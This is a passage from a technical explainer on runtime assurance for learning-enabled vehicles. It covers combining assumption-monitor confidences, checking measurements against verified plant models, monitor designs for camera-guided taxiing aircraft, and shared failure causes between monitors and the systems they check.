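C = M₁ × M₂.

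If the state monitor outputs 0.95 and the model monitor outputs 0.90, C is 0.855, so the proof applies with an estimated probability of 85.5%. The other 14.5% is the estimated probability that at least one assumption fails. It is not the probability of an accident, because the vehicle may stay safe even then. C therefore can't overestimate the chance of safety by more than it overestimates the chance that both assumptions hold.

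Ruchkin and colleagues also prove a minimum for this chance. If the monitors' calibration errors are at most e₁ and e₂, and certain independence conditions hold, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least

(C − e₁)(C − e₂),

provided neither bracket is negative. For a C of 0.855 and perfect calibration, the minimum is 0.73. It is lower than C because the proof uses only the fact that each confidence is at least as high as their product. The largest errors measured for the two monitors were about 0.41 and 0.32, which lower the minimum to 0.24. The theorem therefore promises little for monitors as inaccurate as these.

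Multiplication also lowers the result as the list of assumptions grows. Six assumptions with a confidence of 0.95 each give only 0.74, even if nothing is wrong. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, an earlier proposal without experiments, suggest leaving out assumptions that don't matter at the moment. They list six for a vehicle that must also avoid obstacles. While the vehicle detects no obstacle, it doesn't matter how accurately it measures the distance to one, or whether it sometimes detects obstacles that aren't there. When it does detect one, they treat the possibility of a missed obstacle as irrelevant. That leaves four or five assumptions and a combined confidence of 0.81 or 0.77. (The formula printed in the proposal swaps the conditions on missed and false detections, but the explanation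 beside it is clear.)

### How well the confidences predicted safety

In the 2021 experiment, the vehicle started 12 to 22 m from the pipe, heading towards it at an angle of 5 to 25 degrees, and had to turn sharply before it came within 10 m. Some starting positions lay outside the verified regions. Each run also had a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit the turn, which would break the model assumption.

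Ruchkin and colleagues recorded 194 runs in a detailed simulator that did not exactly match the verified model. They evaluated 3,880 predictions in total, all from the first 20 seconds of each run. They fitted the monitors to a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows how well each method predicted whether the vehicle would stay safe.

| Method | Average calibration error | Largest overestimate | Ranking score |
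|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Product squared | 0.24 | None | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

The largest overestimate is the worst result across ten confidence bands. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

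The product did better than either monitor alone, but its ranking score was only slightly higher than the state monitor's. An overestimate of 0.18 means that an output of 0.90 could correspond to a true chance of 0.72. Squaring the product removed the overestimate but made the output much too low on average, which would cause needless interventions. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate performed well partly because they were trained on runs in which both monitors operated together, data that a developer who builds the monitors separately doesn't have.

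The assumptions were well chosen. When at least one failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so an alarm that correctly reported a failed assumption would rarely have been unnecessary.

Ruchkin and colleagues then made the calibration more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily. This eliminated the product's overestimate for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error from 0.11 to 0.31. The heavier penalty barely helped in their other test, a simulated car that had to gather speed to climb a hill. There the model monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its output was 0.9 or higher. Errors in that range are the most dangerous, because a system would normally leave the untrusted controller in charge when confidence is high. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning instead of the final authority on safety.

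The 3,880 predictions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because predictions made a second apart in the same run are similar. No fallback acted on the confidences, so the results don't show how many unsafe runs a warning could have prevented.

### When the monitors depend on each other

The product rule assumes that the two assumptions fail independently. Ruchkin and colleagues report that this was approximately true in their experiments, and they consider it a cautious assumption unless the failures share a cause. However, a shared cause does fairly little harm to the product as long as the confidences are right. If one assumption holds with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.90, both hold with a probability between 0.85 and 0.90, however their failures are related. A shared cause makes them more likely to fail together, which moves this probability towards 0.90, so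 the product of 0.855 is slightly too low.

Shared causes do more damage when the guarantee needs only one of two assumptions, as with redundant sensors. Independent failures would give a confidence of

1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995.

If the less reliable sensor always fails when the other does, the correct figure is 0.95, and the risk is ten times as high as calculated.

The product rule also requires that the combined figure contain no information about the state assumption beyond what the state monitor's output already provides. Suppose the state monitor outputs 0.95 in 1,000 cases and its assumption fails in 50 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that all 50 failures occur among the 100 cases with murky water. If the model monitor outputs 0.90 in murky water and 0.99 in clear water, the combined figure is 0.855 only in the murky cases. The state assumption fails in half of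 those, so the true probability that both assumptions hold is at most 50%.

The underwater vehicle could have this problem because both monitors use the same measurements and the same model of its motion. In the earlier proposal, Ruchkin and colleagues give the example of murky water, which alone can cause missed obstacles, false obstacles and wrong distances. They recommend monitoring all assumptions about one component together, with a model of how those assumptions are related.

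A false measurement can also leave both confidences high. If the sonar reads 5 m too long, a vehicle 12 m from the pipe appears to be 17 m away, which may lie well inside the verified regions. Its movement still looks normal, because a constant error barely affects the change from one reading to the next. Calibration on runs without this fault would not correct for it.

### Checking each measurement against the plant model

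Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive a yes-or-no check from the safety proof. The proof shows that every movement the model permits is safe. While the system runs, the check tests whether any permitted movement leads from the previous measurement to the current one. If one does, the proof covers what just happened.

In one of their examples, a quantity x changes according to

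ẋ = x² + x.

A change from 2 to 3 passes the check because x can grow that much under this equation, but a change from 2 to 1 fails because a positive x can only grow. For a real system, a theorem prover derives the check before deployment and proves it correct. While running, the system only inserts its measurements into a formula and doesn't have to solve any equations.

If each sensor reading may be wrong by up to Δ, the controller must choose commands that are safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. The monitor only checks whether the model allows a transition between some pair of true values, one within Δ of each reading. This weaker check is enough only because the controller has already allowed for every possible true value.

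Suppose the car approaching the wall measures its speed every 0.1 s as it brakes, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s. At the modelled 8 m/s², its speed should fall by 0.8 m/s between measurements, so successive readings may differ by 0.6 to 1.0 m/s. If the brakes work at half strength, the readings differ by at most 0.6 m/s, and the check fails almost immediately. But if the brakes deliver 7 m/s², the readings differ by 0.5 to 0.9 m/s, and most pairs pass.

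Small errors of this kind can add up. Mitsch and Platzer prove that over n steps, the true value can drift from the predicted one by up to

2Δ(n + 1)

without failing a check that compares only neighbouring readings. They illustrate this with an aircraft that measures the speed of another aircraft, which is a constant 0.5 in the example, with an error of up to 0.1. After ten steps the permitted drift is 2.2, more than four times the speed itself.

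They therefore propose a version that uses earlier readings to keep upper and lower limits on the true value, and tightens them with each new measurement. For the car with brakes at 7 m/s², the predicted and actual drops in speed differ by 0.5 m/s after half a second. Sensor errors can account for at most 0.4 m/s of that difference, so the check is certain to detect the mismatch by then.

### What a passed check establishes

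If the proof is correct and the sensors stay within their error limit, a passed check shows that the system is still in a state the proof covers. The system will remain safe for as long as it keeps behaving like the model, but the check can't show that it will behave that way in the next tenth of a second.

It also doesn't test parts of the model that the system isn't using. Like the uncertainty monitor in RSimplex, it misses weak brakes until the car uses them, and it may miss a stuck fin until the vehicle has to turn. A short brake test at the start of each trip would reveal the weak brakes earlier. The car could then keep its stopping distance at 25 m by driving at 14 m/s instead of 20 m/s.

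The timing also depends on what has gone wrong. If the untrusted controller outputs a command that violates the model, the monitor can replace it before it reaches the motors. The monitor can detect a physical deviation only afterward, in the next measurement. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback can still keep the system safe, but only if it takes over when the deviation starts. A real system detects the deviation at least one measurement later, so it needs a safety margin to cover the delay. Even an immediate alarm would be too late for the car with weak brakes.

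Mitsch and Platzer simulated the checks on several systems with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the checks classified every step correctly. With imperfect sensors, results varied. For a controlled water tank, 6% to 7% of the steps that passed had violated the model, and a similar share of normal steps caused an alarm.

The proofs also assume that the sensors are not faulty. Mitsch and Platzer leave sensor faults to a separate process that compares sensors and removes outliers. The check may happen to detect a faulty sensor if its readings fit no permitted movement, but it misses errors that look like normal motion. As in the mobile network, no check of the same data can distinguish situations that produce identical readings.

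### The taxiing aircraft

A system can avoid some of these limits by using additional sensors that measure something else. The avionics company Collins Aerospace demonstrated this with an aircraft that taxis by camera, using Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and a controller steers by that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

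| Monitor | What it does | Connection to the camera |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Calculates the distance from the centreline by adding up GPS velocity readings | The vision monitor resets its position |
| Vision | Finds the painted line with conventional image processing | Uses camera images |
| Inertial | Calculates the distance by adding up measured accelerations | Starts from the GPS or vision estimate |
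| Confidence | Tests whether the network's input resembles its training data | Uses the network's own images |

A selector continually chooses the distance estimate with the highest confidence. It normally prefers GPS, switches to vision if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and uses the inertial estimate if neither is available. Another component predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue normally, slow down or halt. The developers generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that the software matches them.

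Slowing down reduces the risk and gives the estimates time to improve. An aircraft that taxis at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline, it moves about 2.2 m sideways in that distance. At 5 m/s it stops in about 6 m and moves only about 0.5 m sideways. The aircraft can often avoid a full stop by slowing down, which matters because a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard to others.

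The developers tested the system with deliberately poorly trained networks. They used a network trained only on morning images to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and one trained only on afternoon images to guide it at noon. They demonstrated the morning network first without the monitors and then with them. In both monitored cases the system intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report the number of runs, the distances from the runway's edge or the rate of needless stops, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

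The test also suited the design, because poor training made the network inaccurate but left GPS, the inertial sensors and the conventional vision software unaffected. A camera fault would have been harder to handle, because Cofer's diagram shows only one camera. If the vision monitor mistook another line on the ground for the centreline, it could reset the GPS position to the wrong place. The inertial monitor could then start from that wrong position, and three apparently different estimates would agree.

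Removing these connections would let the position estimates drift, because GPS velocity and acceleration readings both contain small errors that accumulate as the monitors add up the readings. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 0.5 m after 10 seconds and 4.5 m after 30 seconds. The monitors need an occasional outside correction, which the vision monitor provides. An engineer could make this correction safer by rejecting any reset that differs too much from the other estimates.

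Unlike voting, choosing the most confident monitor can also let a single wrong estimate with high confidence win, even when the other two are close together. But a selector can still use the best source when only one is working well.

### A switching rule that uses the camera and the clock

He and Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, propose a similar taxiing system for unmanned aircraft with two neural networks and a conventional fallback. They use simulations to find out which network works better in which conditions, and turn the results into switching rules. In one example, the system may switch to the second network if all of these hold:

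- Autonomous centreline tracking is on.
- The second network has not been active in the last 20 seconds.
- The local time is later than 11:00.
- The camera image has been blurred for at least 10 seconds.

The monitor thus relies on the same camera as the networks. This is reasonable for detecting blur, since the monitor has to examine the image itself, but a sharp image of the wrong line would pass. The rule also depends on the clock, and satellite spoofing has changed the clocks of real aircraft. At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s, the aircraft travels 50 m with a blurred image during the 10-second wait before it can switch.

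He and Schumann also simulated dirt on the camera lens. The first network performed very well with dirt in most positions but failed when it was in a few critical ones. The second was less accurate overall but less sensitive to the dirt. Switching between them could therefore help, but both networks still need a usable image from the same camera. When neither network can meet the requirements, the rules switch to the fallback.

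### Who monitors the monitors

One objection to these designs is that every assumption monitor has assumptions of its own. The underwater vehicle's monitors depend on correct sonar readings and a good motion model. The check by Mitsch and Platzer requires a correct limit on sensor error, and the rule by He and Schumann requires a clock. Adding monitors to test these assumptions would introduce more, so no number of monitors could check them all. Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are simpler to verify than the network they protect.

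A monitor can reduce risk without being perfect, although the objection is correct if the aim is certainty. The size of the reduction depends mainly on what the monitor shares with the system it checks. Suppose an assumption fails once in 10,000 hours. In 20% of these failures, the same cause also disables the monitor. In the other 80%, the monitor detects the failure 90% of the time.

| Monitors | Share of failures that stay silent | One silent failure in |
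|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10,000 hours |
| One | 28% | about 36,000 hours |
| Two of the same kind | 21% | about 48,000 hours |
| One, plus one that the shared cause does not affect | 3% | about 360,000 hours |

A second monitor of the same kind adds little because the same cause disables both. A monitor based on a different physical measurement reduces silent failures far more, even if it is no better at detecting ordinary failures. For the taxiing aircraft, adding a sensor that needs neither the camera nor GPS would make more sense than adding another algorithm for the same images.

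Detecting that the protection is gone also helps only if the operator or the control system can respond usefully. The aircraft can slow down, and an underwater vehicle can abandon its mission before the vehicle is lost. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that the right response depends on the cause, which is a reason to keep the separate confidences as well as the combined figure. For instance, a vehicle with a stuck fin could stay away from the pipe, while one with a faulty sonar might be unable to measure how far away the pipe is.

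If an assumption monitor often reports a loss of protection needlessly, however, people may stop trusting it, as some crews did with terrain warnings.

### Aviation guidance and the quality of inputs

Conventional aviation software standards require developers to show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Developers can't trace a neural network's behaviour to requirements, so they need another route to approval. ASTM standard F3269 provides one for unmanned aircraft, based on runtime assurance. According to Cofer, the standard is meant to let developers improve a complex function after certification without recertifying the whole aircraft.

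As He and Schumann summarise it, the standard treats the output of an AI component as "unassured" even if the component's inputs are assured. The monitor is conventional software with its own certification, and the fallback is assured too. Their summary includes no rule on how accurate the monitor's own inputs must be or whether it may share sensors with the AI component. Certifying the monitor's software would not settle either point, since correct software can still receive a false measurement, as happened on Qantas flight 72.

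Some requirements on inputs follow from a safety proof. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, apply the proof rule described in the first section to unmanned aircraft, and note that NASA has also published guidance on runtime assurance. In one example, a drone follows another and must not come too close. Both fly at speeds between V_min and V_max, and the follower can brake at A. To complete the proof, Slagel and colleagues had to require that the time τ between checks satisfy

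τ ≤ (V_max − V_min) / A.

For speeds between 5 and 15 m/s and braking of 2 m/s², the monitor must receive new data at least every 5 seconds. A timer that raises an alarm when data arrive late can easily check this. Meeting this limit alone does not make the drone safe, because the trigger condition must also allow for the interval between checks, as it did for the car. The proof also uses the drones' exact positions, so it sets no limit on how wrong the position data may be.

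A developer could extend this approach by stating, for each monitor input, the maximum permitted error and age, and which components share its source. *Towards Safe World Models* supports identifying shared sources for world models, learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It warns that a model which both predicts the future and evaluates plans can make the same error in both roles, because both rely on the same data and internal representations. The evaluation's value depends on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system it evaluates.

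Even if the design is independent on paper, the switch to the fallback still needs testing. He and Schumann list potentially harmful transients during switching as future work, and SOTER's drone crashed 34 times after its monitor had correctly triggered a switch. A useful test would disable a shared source, such as the camera, while the aircraft is moving, and measure whether the monitor detects the loss, how long the switch takes and whether the fallback can still stop the aircraft on the runway.
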